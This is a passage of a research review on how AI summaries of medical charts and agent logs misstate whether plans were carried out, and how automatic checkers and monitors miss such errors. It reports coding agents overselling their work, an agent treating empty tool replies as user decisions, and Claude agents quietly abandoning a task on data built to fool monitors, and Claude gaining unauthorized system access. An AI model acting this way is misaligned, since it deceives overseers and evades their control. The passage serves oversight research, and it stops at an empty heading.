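Five errors in 113 events is 4.4%, but a sample of this size is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 10%. The task was also easier in one respect than summarizing ordinary notes, because the system worked from coded entries in time order and did not have to work out the sequence of events from a doctor's account that jumps back in time. The annotators checked only the events that the system reported, so if it left out the entry that resolved a problem, they had no event to mark as wrong.

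*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) used 70 invented primary-care records, each covering ten contacts over at least two years. Primary-care doctors wrote the records, and GPT-4 condensed each one into about 100 words. Three doctors then rated each summary. In their comments, they pointed out 11 inaccuracies.

One of these involved a test that had not yet taken place. GPT-4 wrote that a doctor had increased a diabetes drug because the patient's condition was getting worse. In the record, the doctor increased it because the patient tolerated the lower dose, and the repeat blood test was still to come. The rater called this a hallucination, and the reason for the increase was invented, but the summary also implied that the pending test already had a result. Anyone who believed it might not check whether the test had been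 done.

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The table puts the main counts side by side.

| Study | What the rate measures | Result | Model | Source | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Note sentences with a negation error | 56 of 12,999 (0.43%) | GPT-4 | One consultation, about 110 sentences | Doctors, two per note |
| Fox and colleagues | Notes with any verified error | 177 of 565 (31.3%) | Three commercial products | One consultation | Language models; doctors checked samples |
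| Fox and colleagues | Consultations in which a note recorded a planned test as done | 11 of 142 (7.7%) | Three commercial products | One consultation | Language models; doctors checked samples |
| Williams and colleagues | Summaries with any inaccuracy | 10 of 100 (10%) | GPT-4 | One note, about 800 words | Trainee doctors, two per summary |
| Golchini and colleagues | Old conditions or results presented as current | Seen but not counted | GPT-4o | Up to seven notes, about 5,600 words | The researchers |
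| Zhang and colleagues | Timeline events with an error of timing | 608 of 15,891 (3.8%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | One discharge summary, about 1,800 words | Reviewers guided by clinicians |
| Zhang and colleagues | Errors in summaries written from corrected timelines | 39 in 52 summaries | Gemini 2.5 Pro | A corrected timeline | LLM judge, then human review |
| Zeng and colleagues | Reported events with an error of timing | 5 of 113 (4.4%) | GPT-4.1-mini | Several years of coded entries | A doctor and a doctoral student |
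| Shemtob and colleagues | Inaccuracies that raters mentioned | 11 in 70 summaries | GPT-4 | Ten contacts over at least two years | Doctors, three per summary |

The percentages have different denominators, which can make a worse result look better. Asgari and colleagues' overall hallucination rate of 1.47% is far below Fox and colleagues' 31.3%, but the first is a share of sentences and excludes omissions, while the second is a share of notes and includes them. Counting hallucinations and omissions together, Asgari and colleagues found 4.2 errors per note, almost four times the 1.1 findings per note in Fox and colleagues' study, even with duplicates included in the latter. The two studies used many of the same consultations.

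Document length also affects how many errors a given error rate produces. Zhang and colleagues' system split each discharge summary into about 306 events, so an error rate of 3.8% meant nearly 12 errors per document. GPT-4's consultation notes averaged 29 sentences, so a negation error rate of 0.43% meant about one error in every eight notes.

A better denominator would be the number of chances to make the error. For planned-as-done errors, that is the number of plans in the source, and for negation errors it is mainly the number of denials. None of these studies gives either number. If one sentence in five in a consultation note reported a denial, and all the negation errors occurred in those sentences, an error rate of 0.43% of all sentences would be about 2% of denials. Fox and colleagues had the same problem with the invented physical examinations. They could report a count but no rate,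 because they did not know how many of their consultations had taken place by telephone.

The studies also differed in how thoroughly they checked for errors. In Asgari and colleagues' study, doctors inspected every sentence. Shemtob and colleagues counted errors from raters' optional comments, so their total would miss any error that no rater mentioned.

Even within one study, the average error rate depends on the mix of cases. In Fox and colleagues' test, the share of notes with an error ranged from 13.5% for one set of invented consultations to 43.4% for the mock primary-care consultations. One product had the lowest error rate and supplied half the notes, which lowered the average.

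The results for single visits suggest that roughly one short note in ten contains at least one status or negation error. Such errors affected between 6 and 9 of Williams and colleagues' 100 summaries, and negation errors alone affected at most about 12% of Asgari and colleagues' notes. Notes from about 8% of Fox and colleagues' consultations recorded planned tests as completed. The rate could be lower for the best current models, because the first two studies used a 2023 version of GPT-4.

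There is no basis for a similar estimate for long charts. Golchini and colleagues did not count the errors, and their model had about a tenth as much text available as the median emergency chart that Patterson and colleagues measured for 2022. Zeng and colleagues' records cover several years but contain no free text. The error rate per summary could be much higher for long charts, because they contain more problems that have resolved and more entries that later ones have overturned.

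### How often people make the same errors

A model's error rate means little unless we know how often a doctor would make the same mistake. Several studies have compared models with people, with mixed results.

Some studies found people and models about equally accurate. In Shemtob and colleagues' test, doctors and GPT-4 each summarized the 70 records, and raters identified 12 inaccuracies in the doctors' summaries and 11 in GPT-4's. The raters gave the doctors' summaries a slightly higher overall score, 7.39 out of 10 compared with 7.00. They were not supposed to know who had written each summary, but they guessed correctly about 90% of the time, so their opinions of AI could have affected the scores.

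Asgari and colleagues report that clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's but fewer omissions. They also cite Moramarco and colleagues (2022), who found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written consultation note. BART, an older language model, made 3.9 errors and 6.6 omissions per note.

Other comparisons favour people. Fox and colleagues did not test human notes, but they cite two studies that did. Palm and colleagues (2025), who worked for a scribe company, found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes about the same visits. Their raters answered a single yes-or-no question, so the result depends heavily on what they counted as a hallucination. Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared eleven AI scribes with eighteen human note-takers on five standard cases. Thirty raters scored the human notes higher on every aspect of quality.

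Golchini and colleagues found the largest advantage for a model. Twenty-one emergency physicians compared opening sentences by GPT-4o with those by the treating doctors, without knowing which was which. On a five-point scale, they rated the model 4.18 for accuracy and the doctors 3.40. They preferred the model's sentence in 50 of 99 cases and the doctor's in 38, with no preference in 11.

That comparison was somewhat unfair to the doctors. They had spoken to their patients, but the raters saw only the patient's age, sex and complaint and the old notes available to the model. Something a doctor had learned at the bedside could therefore look like an error. One rater rejected a doctor's sentence because the patient was "not actually on oxygen". The doctor may have copied an outdated detail, or the patient may have arrived at the emergency department on oxygen. Golchini and colleagues accept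 that their results probably overstate the model's advantage. Only one physician rated each pair, so the study could not measure agreement between raters.

High accuracy ratings do not show that summaries are free of status errors. In one pair of sentences, one by a doctor and one by a model, the rater noticed that both stated as fact that the patient had a blood clot in a vein of the brain. Doctors had suspected a clot at first, but the final scan did not appear to show one.

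None of these comparisons reports a separate human rate for status or negation errors, so nobody yet knows whether models make them more often than doctors do. The blood clot example suggests that both models and doctors can be misled when a possible diagnosis is prominent in the record but the statement ruling it out is easy to miss.

Records can also contain conflicting statements before any model reads them. Zhang and colleagues describe a patient whose psychiatrists wrote during the stay that the patient was not currently depressed, although depression was still among the diagnoses at discharge. A summary could accurately repeat either statement and still mislead the reader. The safest summary would include both and identify who made each.

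### Case files in courts and social services

All of these counts come from medicine, and there are good reasons not to apply them to other case files. In a medical note, "denies chest pain" usually means about the same as "no chest pain", because the patient knows best whether they are in pain. A summary that replaces one with the other rarely does harm, and a checker would probably accept it.

In a child-protection file, changing "the father denies hitting the child" to "the father did not hit the child" could be serious, because it turns one party's account of a disputed event into a statement that settles the dispute in his favour. A method that treats a denial as proof of absence, as NegEx does with clinical findings, would miss the difference.

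A court order stays in force, however old it is, until it expires or a court changes it, and a more recent letter from one of the parties cannot cancel it. An allegation can also remain in the file long after the person who made it has withdrawn it. To measure errors in case records, researchers would need to record who made each statement, what authority that person had, and whether the statement was still current.

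## What is known about summaries of AI agents' logs

It matters who made each statement in an agent's log. Some entries come from the software that runs the agent's tools, and others are the agent's own account of what it did. Researchers have measured how often agents overstate their success in these accounts and how well models find the decisions a user should check. There is much less evidence on how often summaries of the logs misstate an item's status.

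### Two sources of a false "done"

The faulty summary of the invented log included the sentence "The agent has notified the data owner." The log contains only a plan to do so. Suppose the agent had also written a closing report for the user. The false sentence could then have arisen in two ways:

- The agent's report claimed that it had notified the owner, and the summarizer repeated the claim.
- The agent's report correctly listed the notification as still to do, and the summarizer turned the plan into a completed act.

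The overseer would read the same sentence in either case, but the remedies differ. In the first case, the agent needs to report more accurately, or the summarizer needs to check the agent's report against the tool log. In the second case, only the summarizer is at fault.

*MCAIR* (2026) gives a formal definition of a false completion report. Let x be the user's instruction, τ the trajectory and R the agent's final report. The value φ_exec(x, τ) is 1 if the trajectory supports the view that the agent completed the task as required, and 0 if it doesn't. The value φ_report(x, R) is 1 if the report claims or strongly implies completion. The report is unfaithful when

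φ_exec(x, τ) < φ_report(x, R),

which can happen only if the first value is 0 and the second is 1. Adding the summary as a third value separates the two sources of error. The table does this for the claim that the agent notified the owner.

| Log supports the claim | Agent's report makes the claim | Summary makes the claim | What the summarizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | Inherited the agent's error |
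| No | No | Yes | Introduced an error |
| No | Yes | No | Corrected the agent's error |
| Yes | Yes | No | Left out a completed act, or reported it as still to do |

The table tests one claim, whereas *MCAIR* tests the task as a whole. If the user had asked the agent only to move the customer records, the agent would pass the *MCAIR* test by moving them, even if it then lied about the notification.

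A summarizer that trusts the agent's prose over tool results will repeat such errors. It is easy to rely too much on the agent's closing report, because it is already short and organised by outcome, while tool output is long and needs interpretation. The evidence against a claim may also be a missing log entry. For example, no entry records that a message was not sent, so the summarizer has to look for an outgoing message and infer from its absence that none was sent.

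In other cases the log contains positive evidence that the agents ignored. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) read 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems in full. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, or about 60 runs, no agent acted on it. A summarizer that relied on what the agents wrote could easily have passed the error on to an overseer.

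Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, give a hypothetical example from web browsing. A summary describes how an agent found a product that met all the user's constraints, but the agent had failed to apply the correct filters and had missed a product that qualified. To discover the mistake, the user would need to see the results page with its filter settings, because the chosen product's page is the same whether or not the agent filtered the search.

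The three researchers also examined 96 real web tasks and found that only about a quarter of the agents' steps helped show how the agent reached its answer. They did not count failed attempts among those steps. But when a summary claims success, a failed attempt to set a filter may be the most important step in the log.

Tool results can mislead a summarizer too. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* describes a run in which the coding agent Codex had to check a live connection to an outside service. All four checks passed, and the agent reported success, but the software had reused a stored response and made no live request. A summarizer that copied the test results instead of the agent's prose would have made the same mistake unless it found out where the response came from.

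### How often coding agents oversell their work

In 2026, researchers searched 8,600 real coding sessions for what they called overselling, in which an agent gives the user a materially better picture of its work than the evidence supports. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and from the researchers' own use of coding agents.

Claude Opus 5, acting as the judge, listed the agent's claims about what the agent had done or checked, then looked for evidence in the tool output and the agent's reasoning. A claim counted as overselling if the evidence contradicted it, or if the agent presented something it had never tested as verified. Plans labelled as plans and gaps that the agent disclosed did not count.

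The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. A case counted as severe if it had serious consequences, such as untested code going live, or if the agent's conduct was flagrant, such as inventing test results.

In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a project and record the answers. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent took each one as a choice by the user and wrote the "decisions" to a file that later agents would treat as settled. A summarizer that read only this file could not have known that the user had never answered. In a milder case, an agent listed a new menu link as verified although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it.

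The researchers refined the judge's instructions on 100 random sessions and compared its results with a small set they had labelled by hand. They then used a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to argue against every severe finding and decide whether to overturn it, and they reviewed the disagreements. These steps mainly guard against false alarms, so they show little about how many severe cases the judge missed. The researchers say misleading omissions were especially hard to find because spotting them meant checking the whole session.

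The 1.8% could be higher or lower than the share of closing reports that contain a false "done". It leaves out milder cases and honest mistakes, such as an agent misreading a test result, which would mislead an overseer just as much. But the judge rated each session at its worst point, so a false claim counted even if the agent corrected it a few messages later and its closing report was accurate.

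Agents may also fail to report at all. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), software stopped a run if the agent left out a required progress marker or claimed to have finished before it had. Missing markers ended 22.7% of runs, and premature claims ended 1.6%. The second figure might have been higher if fewer runs had stopped before the agent could claim completion. The paper concludes that an agent's progress report is useful evidence but unsafe to rely on alone when the software can work out the status from its own events.

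### Finding the decisions a user should check

In this research, a monitor is a model that reads an agent's work and points out what a person should verify. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* introduces AgentMonBench, which tests monitors on three sets of 100 examples.

| Set | How the researchers built it | What the monitor must find |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Deleted 484 conditions from the documents that describe 100 programs | Behaviour in the code that the document no longer specifies |
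| SilentSwap | Changed five behaviours in each of 100 programs without making the existing tests fail | The changed behaviours |
| FeedbackTrace | Cut off 100 real SWE-chat sessions just before the user objected to something | The decision behind the objection |

FeedbackTrace is the closest of the three to summarizing a log. The decision to be verified can be a choice, an action, an omission or a claim of success. It must matter to the user, and the user must not have approved or resolved it later in the session. Agreeing to the overall goal does not count as approving every choice the agent made. Under the instructions, monitors must also distinguish planned from executed actions and attempted from successful ones. The scores do not measure how often monitors confused these statuses.

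The researchers compared monitors that read the original log with monitors that read the paper's "evidence graph", which groups the agent's work by task and activity and links back to the log. The table shows the FeedbackTrace scores, where 1 is perfect. The decision score measures how well the monitor's finding matched the reference decision, and the evidence score is the share of sessions in which the monitor cited at least one correct log entry.

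| Monitor | Decision, original log | Decision, evidence graph | Evidence, original log | Evidence, evidence graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.460 | 0.485 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.513 | 0.508 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.480 | 0.493 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.378 | 0.480 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.415 | 0.480 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.258 | 0.280 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
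| Kimi K3 | 0.420 | 0.505 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.443 | 0.518 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

The graph helped every monitor find evidence and helped all but one identify the decision, but no decision score rose much above 0.5. Two language models graded the decisions. Their scores for the same monitor differed by almost 0.1 on average but agreed on which monitors the graph had helped.

Links to the log alone were not enough. When the researchers kept the links but stopped grouping related entries into activities, GLM-5.3's decision score fell by 0.110, more than the 0.075 it had gained from the graph. Kimi K3 lost nearly all of its gain. Luna, which had gained little, lost only 0.008.

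Three monitors that read the original log did worse on longer sessions. On average, they cited a correct entry in 67% of the shortest third of sessions but only 42% of the longest third. The graph raised the figure for the longest third to 53%. The median session in that third was about 86,000 tokens, less than 1% of the length of the 13-million-token run that Pilditch and colleagues analysed.

In the main test, monitors were also told that every session contained a decision to find. In a separate test, half of the 100 sessions contained none. Luna, reading the original log, flagged 90% of the sessions that warranted a warning and 88% of those that did not, so its warnings barely distinguished the two. GLM-5.3 flagged 54% and 16% respectively with the evidence graph, compared with 46% and 36% without it.

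These monitors were instructed to find one important decision, not to write a general summary, and they often missed it. A summarizer without that instruction might well leave the decision out.

### When progress indicators look healthy

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, describes a case in which neither scores nor summaries of agents' work revealed a problem. Anthropic had asked several Claude agents to search for training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model misaligned. The agents shared a notebook and sent their data to an automatic scorer. Researchers followed the project mainly through the scores, the data and summaries.

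One agent became uneasy about the task, decided to refine existing methods and stop looking for new ones, and recorded this in the notebook. Other agents followed its example. According to the commentary, the scores still looked normal. Three days later, someone noticed that progress was slow, opened the notebook and found the agents' refusals.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi also writes that a manual review of the notebook revealed the refusals after three days. He sees the case as more a failure of process, and perhaps of trust, than of alignment, and argues that Claude should be free to refuse such work openly.

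Neither commentary quotes the summaries the researchers read. If those summaries described the search for new methods as ongoing, they contained a status error, because the agents had abandoned the search. If they described only the data the agents had produced, every sentence might have been true, but a reader would probably still have assumed the search was under way.

A search through many logs can also look complete when it is not. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems. It disclosed three in July 2026. The scan relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic discovered them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident. Reporting the three incidents found by the scan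 as the total number would have been wrong, and the invented summary made the same mistake about the access-log scan.

### How researchers measure whether log summaries are faithful

Research on software logs offers only limited help. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviews 145 papers that apply language models to the logs of ordinary programs. About two-thirds of the work is on detecting anomalies or converting log lines into structured data. Most work on summarizing logs is recent, and the review emphasises that keeping what operators read faithful to the logs is a challenge in real-world use. Software logs are also easier to summarize than agents' logs in one respect, because they don't usually contain an agent's account of its own success.

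Much of the work on reading agents' logs has aimed to find out whether test scores can be trusted. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that a pass or fail can hide cheating, faulty tests and dangerous actions. They advise evaluators looking for rare and serious events, such as a deleted database, to miss as few cases as possible, since people can check the flagged ones by hand. The overselling study instead prioritized avoiding false alarms. The American standards agency NIST (2025) called the reliability of transcript review systems an important area for further work.

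Existing error labels tend to be too broad to isolate errors of status. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compares a judge that sees only a customer-service agent's goal and final answer with one that sees every step. One of its labels covers any final reply that asserts something no observation supports. This label would apply both to an agent that invented a refund and to one that reported a planned refund as already made.

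*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traces errors in compaction summaries to their consequences. Language models examined 44 failed runs, looked for the action that caused each failure, checked whether it followed from an entry in the summary, and judged whether the earlier tool output supported that entry. In one run, the summary gave $531 as the amount sent to one roommate, contradicting the transactions in the log, and the agent used that figure in its final total. In another, the summary added a requirement to report a transaction, although the user had asked only for a refund.

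Neither example is a clear status or negation error. The sample is also small, since the 44 runs came from 11 scenarios and the paper excludes nine runs because their task was faulty. The annotators examined only failed runs, so the results cannot show how often summaries in general contain such errors.

Chu's count of false permissions directly measures status errors, but it covers only one kind of item in summaries by two small models. Woolford and Suzuki's count covers a single coding session. Nobody seems to have published a count of status and negation errors across all the important items in log summaries written for overseers.

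### A small experiment that would count the errors

A small study would be enough for a first count. Researchers could write logs for 20 jobs, each with five items like those in the invented log. Each item would have two versions that differ in one entry and require different summaries.

| Item | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | Completes, and a later check restores it | Completes, but a later check cannot read it |
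| Tests | Three fail, then all pass | Three fail and are still failing at the end |
| Old table | The user forbids deletion | The user forbids deletion, then allows it |
| Data owner | The agent plans to send a message | The agent plans to send a message, then sends it |
| Customer emails | One scan finds no evidence of exposure | A full investigation rules out exposure |

Each job would produce two logs that together contain both versions of every item, so a summarizer that always guessed the usual outcome would get half the items wrong. Ordinary tool output could bring each log up to about 54,000 tokens, the average length of a FeedbackTrace session. Related entries could be close together in some cases and far apart in others.

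Each log would have two possible endings, to separate the two sources of a false "done". The agent's closing report would be accurate in one and would misstate two of the five items in the other. This makes 80 logs in all.

Three summarizers would be enough for a start. The first could be a leading model prompted with "Summarize the log." The second could be the same model with instructions like those in *GenMem* (2026), which include separate fields for concrete evidence, signs of success and poorly supported points. Those instructions have no field for work that is planned but not done, so the summaries might still describe planned work as done. The third could be another company's model with the same prompt as the first.

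Two people who had not seen the logs would then read each summary and answer five questions, such as "Does the old table have a usable backup?" They could answer yes, no or "cannot tell", and "cannot tell" would count as an omission. This would also catch true but misleading sentences such as "The backup completed at 10:02". The three summarizers would produce 240 summaries, so each rater would give 1,200 answers. At half a minute per answer, that would take about ten hours.

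For each summarizer, the main results would be

introduced error rate = wrong items ÷ 200, using the logs with accurate reports

inherited error rate = p_false − p_accurate

where p_false is the share of the 80 misstated items that the summary gets wrong in the same way as the agent's report. The value p_accurate is the share of those same items with the same wrong answer when the agent's report is accurate. Subtracting it removes errors that the summarizer would have made anyway.

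If a summarizer got 10 of the 200 items wrong, its estimated error rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%. The true uncertainty would be somewhat greater, because items in the same log are related. The experiment could distinguish a summarizer that gets 5% of items wrong from one that gets 20% wrong, but it could not reliably rank the five kinds of item. Each kind would appear only 40 times with an accurate report, and a summarizer that made no errors on 40 items could still have a true error rate of about 7%.

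These would be rates per opportunity, which the medical studies do not provide. To estimate how many errors an ordinary summary contains, researchers would also have to count the plans, reversals and denials in a sample of real logs, such as the SWE-chat sessions.

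## Whether automatic checks catch these errors

Hospitals and software companies produce too many summaries to check by hand, so developers automate the checking. The checker may be a small trained model that scores each sentence, a set of hand-written rules, or an LLM judge, which is a language model asked to find errors. These tools often detect facts that a summary has added or altered. They are much less reliable when a later entry in the record overturns a statement that an earlier entry supported, or when the summary omits that later entry.

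### How software checks a claim

Most checkers split the summary into claims, find the passages in the record that are most similar to each claim, and test whether those passages support it. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, use a version designed for documents too long to check in one piece. For a summary sentence s and retrieved passages d₁ to d_K,

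score(s) = max{M(s, d₁), …, M(s, d_K)}

where M measures how well a passage supports the sentence. The summary's score is the average over its sentences.

Taking the maximum makes sense if one passage is enough to establish a claim, because irrelevant passages then do no harm. But it also ignores contradictions. If the software checked "The backup completed" against the invented log, it would probably retrieve both the 10:02 entry, in which the backup completes, and the 11:05 entry, in which the backup file is unreadable. If M is 0.95 for the first and 0.05 for the second, the claim scores 0.95, and retrieving more passages can never lower that score.

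Taking the minimum would flag the backup claim, but also the correct claim "All tests pass", because three tests failed in an earlier run. An average would make both claims look doubtful. The two cases differ in the order of the entries, which none of these formulas uses.

Adding context around each passage helps only if the entry that cancels it is nearby. Mujahid and colleagues tried adding up to two sentences on each side. In the log, five sentences separate the completed backup from the failed restore check, and in a patient's chart the gap could be hundreds of notes.

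Checkers with access to the whole record may do better. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Chung and colleagues tested checkers on statements from AI-written summaries of hospital stays. The best checker had the patient's record and agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements.

The 93.2% agreement is encouraging, but agreement can be high even when a checker misses most errors. In the timelines that Zhang and colleagues studied, about 4% of events contained an error, so a checker that approved everything would have agreed with the human reviewers about 96% of the time. Interpreting the 93.2% requires knowing how many of the statements were wrong. The figure also doesn't account for anything the summaries left out.

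### How consistency metrics respond to negation

A consistency metric is a program that serves as M in the formula. Mujahid and colleagues tested six of them on summaries of science-fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and computer-science papers. GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways meant to leave it just as accurate. One rewrite introduced logically equivalent negations, such as "The tests do not fail" for "The tests pass". A reliable metric would give both versions the same score.

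UniEval performed poorly on the negated summaries in all three sets. MiniCheck's scores barely changed after most rewrites, but it performed poorly on negation, especially in the legal summaries. AlignScore's scores for legal summaries fell sharply after negation, and also after paraphrasing or shortening. A correct summary could therefore lose points for stating a status in the negative, which is often the natural way to state it, as in "The agent has not notified the data owner."

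This test measures only false alarms. It included no negations that change the meaning, so it cannot show whether a metric would detect a summary that reversed the user's instruction about the old table. GPT-4o may also have changed the meaning of some summaries by accident, since only an automatic check screened its rewrites. The metrics date from 2021 to 2024, and newer models may handle negation better.

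The scores also depended on how much context the metric received. AlignScore's average for the original legal summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.64 when the software added two sentences on each side of the retrieved passage. A pass mark chosen for one setting would therefore be of little use with another.

### Rules for negation and time order

Hand-written rules are easier to inspect than a trained metric. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that breaks the summary and the patient's record into small statements, each with an entity, an attribute, a value and a time. The program pairs each summary statement with the most similar statement in the record and then applies its hand-written rules.

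The negation rule reports a conflict when

a_S = a_E and neg(p_S) ≠ neg(p_E)

Here p_S is the statement in the summary, p_E is its match in the record, a_S and a_E are their attributes, and neg shows whether a statement contains a negation. The program detects negation from cue words, as NegEx does. For example, the rule would flag "antibiotics were not prescribed" if the record describes three days of intravenous antibiotics.

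Another rule requires any two events, i and j, to occur in the same order in the summary as in the record:

t_i^S < t_j^S ⇔ t_i^E < t_j^E

A summary stating that a fever resolved before discharge would break this rule if the fever lasted until discharge.

The researchers tested the program on 3,786 statements from 104 summaries. It had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82, where 1 is perfect. These scores combine all the rules, including those for numbers and omissions, so they don't show how well the negation and time rules work separately. Clinicians reviewed the extracted statements, and missing times were a common extraction error. The program might do worse without that review.

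The negation rule should catch "The agent will delete the old table" in the faulty summary of the invented log, because the user told the agent not to delete it. The rule would probably miss "The migration exposed no customer emails", because it would count both that sentence and the log entry, "no evidence that the migration exposed customer emails", as negated. The time rule could not test "Three tests are failing", because that sentence mentions only one event.

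The backup error would also be hard to catch. The program compares each claim with a single statement from the record, and "The backup completed" is most like the 10:02 entry. A separate rule looks for important facts missing from the summary, but it compares only the entity and the attribute. If the program had stored both backup entries under "backup" and "status", it would treat the failed restore check as covered.

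Some checkers work out a claim's status before looking for evidence. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes EHR-Inspector, which uses a language model to compare clinical notes with a hospital's tables of measurements, prescriptions and procedures. The model labels each item in a note Past, Active or Plan, and the system checks only the Active ones. The tables mostly cover the current hospital stay, so searching them for a planned drug or an old operation would produce false alarms.

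The same approach could catch summaries that report planned events as done. If a summary reported a planned scan as done, the system would label the scan Active and find no record of it in the tables. The system would miss the opposite error, because a completed scan described as planned would never reach the checking step.

A hospital's notes can also disagree with its own data tables. Kwon and colleagues had annotators compare 8,042 items in 105 notes with the tables, and 27% of the items were inconsistent. In discharge summaries, 42% were. A summary that accurately repeated an inconsistent item could fail a check against the tables.

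### When the summary omits the reversal

If a summary leaves out the failed restore check, software that tests the summary's claims has no claim about that check to test. An LLM judge that reads both the record and the summary could in principle detect the omission.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper to their study of commercial scribes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether an LLM judge catches errors in consultation notes. They made pairs of notes that differed by one planted error. In 293 pairs the flawed note was missing a fact, and in 202 it had an added or altered one. Eight versions of the judge assessed every note without being told which were flawed.

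The eight versions of the judge rated the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs with an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with a missing fact, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 50%. Two of the versions had the same weakness when rerun with another company's model. The paper cites an explanation from an earlier benchmark, AbsenceBench, that a gap gives the model's attention no text to connect to.

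These percentages come from comparing two versions of a note, but a judge in ordinary use is given only one. The judges that gave a yes-or-no verdict on accuracy and completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with a missing fact, and also about 32% of the complete notes.

Asking about specific facts worked better. In one method, a model listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, graded their importance, and checked whether each appeared in the note. The software flagged the note if a critical fact was missing. Another method used a single long prompt for listing and checking the facts, and let the model reason first.

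| Method | Notes with a missing fact that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged | What the reader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scoring judge without a fact list | 8.3% | 6.5% | A score |
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | The missing fact and its importance |
| One long prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | A score |

Even the best method missed more than 60% of the flawed notes. The two methods that listed facts did especially badly on notes that had lost the main statement of a fact but still mentioned it elsewhere. Of 57 such notes, the separate checks flagged none and the long prompt flagged four.

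On real notes from the commercial scribes, false alarms were much more common. The separate checks flagged 52% of notes with a confirmed omission and 22% of notes with no confirmed error. The long prompt flagged 85% and 44%. Some of these false alarms may have been real omissions, because the earlier review used a strict standard for confirming errors.

Listing facts should help with status errors, but only if the list describes how things stand at the end of the record. A plain list of facts from the invented log would include the run with three failed tests, and the checker might then flag a correct summary for leaving it out. Avoiding this requires working out which entries are obsolete, the same task the summarizer may have got wrong. Fox and colleagues used records of single consultations, so their results don't show how well a model would do this for a long chart.

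A fact list is also poor at detecting false additions, because an extra statement doesn't remove any of the listed facts. In the pairs where one note had an added or altered fact, comparing the share of listed facts that each note covered identified the flawed note only 66% of the time. A system that uses such a list therefore needs a second check on the statements in the summary.

### When equal totals hide different errors

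An automatic check can flag about the right number of errors and still miss every error of one kind. When Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro check their hospital timelines, it flagged 602 timing errors, close to the 608 human reviewers had found.

But the judge missed 169 of the 175 cases, mostly old prescriptions, in which the timeline gave a date to something that the document only placed before the admission. The reviewers had not marked about a third of the errors the judge reported. Many of those involved date ranges or imprecise dates, where it is less clear what counts as an error.

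On the finished summaries, by contrast, the judge raised many false alarms. Reviewers rejected most of its 262 findings and upheld only five of the 100 it made about a single summary. The judge still ranked the summaries in roughly the same order as the reviewers, with a correlation of 0.77. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge can help people decide which summaries to read first but should not be used to measure an error rate. The reviewers worked from the judge's list and struck out false alarms, so this comparison provides little information about errors the judge missed.

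### How the review instruction sets the error count

A judge can also produce very different counts from the same evidence, depending on its instructions. In their study of commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues had the same model review 1,295 possible errors from 115 notes under two instructions. Under the strict one, the model was to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to. Under the lenient one, it was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the patient's record.

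The model upheld 9.3% of the possible errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. The full strict procedure, which used several models, found at least one error in 27.8% of the notes, compared with 96.5% under the lenient instruction.

Changing the model mattered less. A model from another company upheld 17.8% under the strict instruction. Combining the two models, with a third to settle disagreements, gave 10.3%.

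Neither instruction gives a true error rate, though the strict one probably undercounts. Two clinicians reviewed 13 possible errors that the strict reviewers had rated important but rejected. The clinicians didn't know about the rejections, and they judged all 13 errors to be real. However, they accepted all but one of the items they saw in these sessions, so they may have tended to agree with whatever they were shown.

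The strict instruction has a particular effect on counts of status errors. Across the whole study, the share of possible errors that the reviewing models upheld varied widely by type:

| Type of possible error | Reviewed | Upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 32.2% |
| Reversed polarity | 167 | 14.4% |
| Wrong or invented timing | 366 | 10.7% |
| Plan or possibility written as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

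A plan recorded as done is harder to confirm as an error than a wrong dose, which can be checked against the number in the transcript. If a doctor said "we'll get a heart tracing", a reviewer looking for any defence of the note might argue that the test was effectively ordered. The 4.5% may also be low because the initial search proposed many weak examples. A strict judge finding few planned-as-done errors is therefore poor evidence that such errors are rare.

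### Asking about status directly

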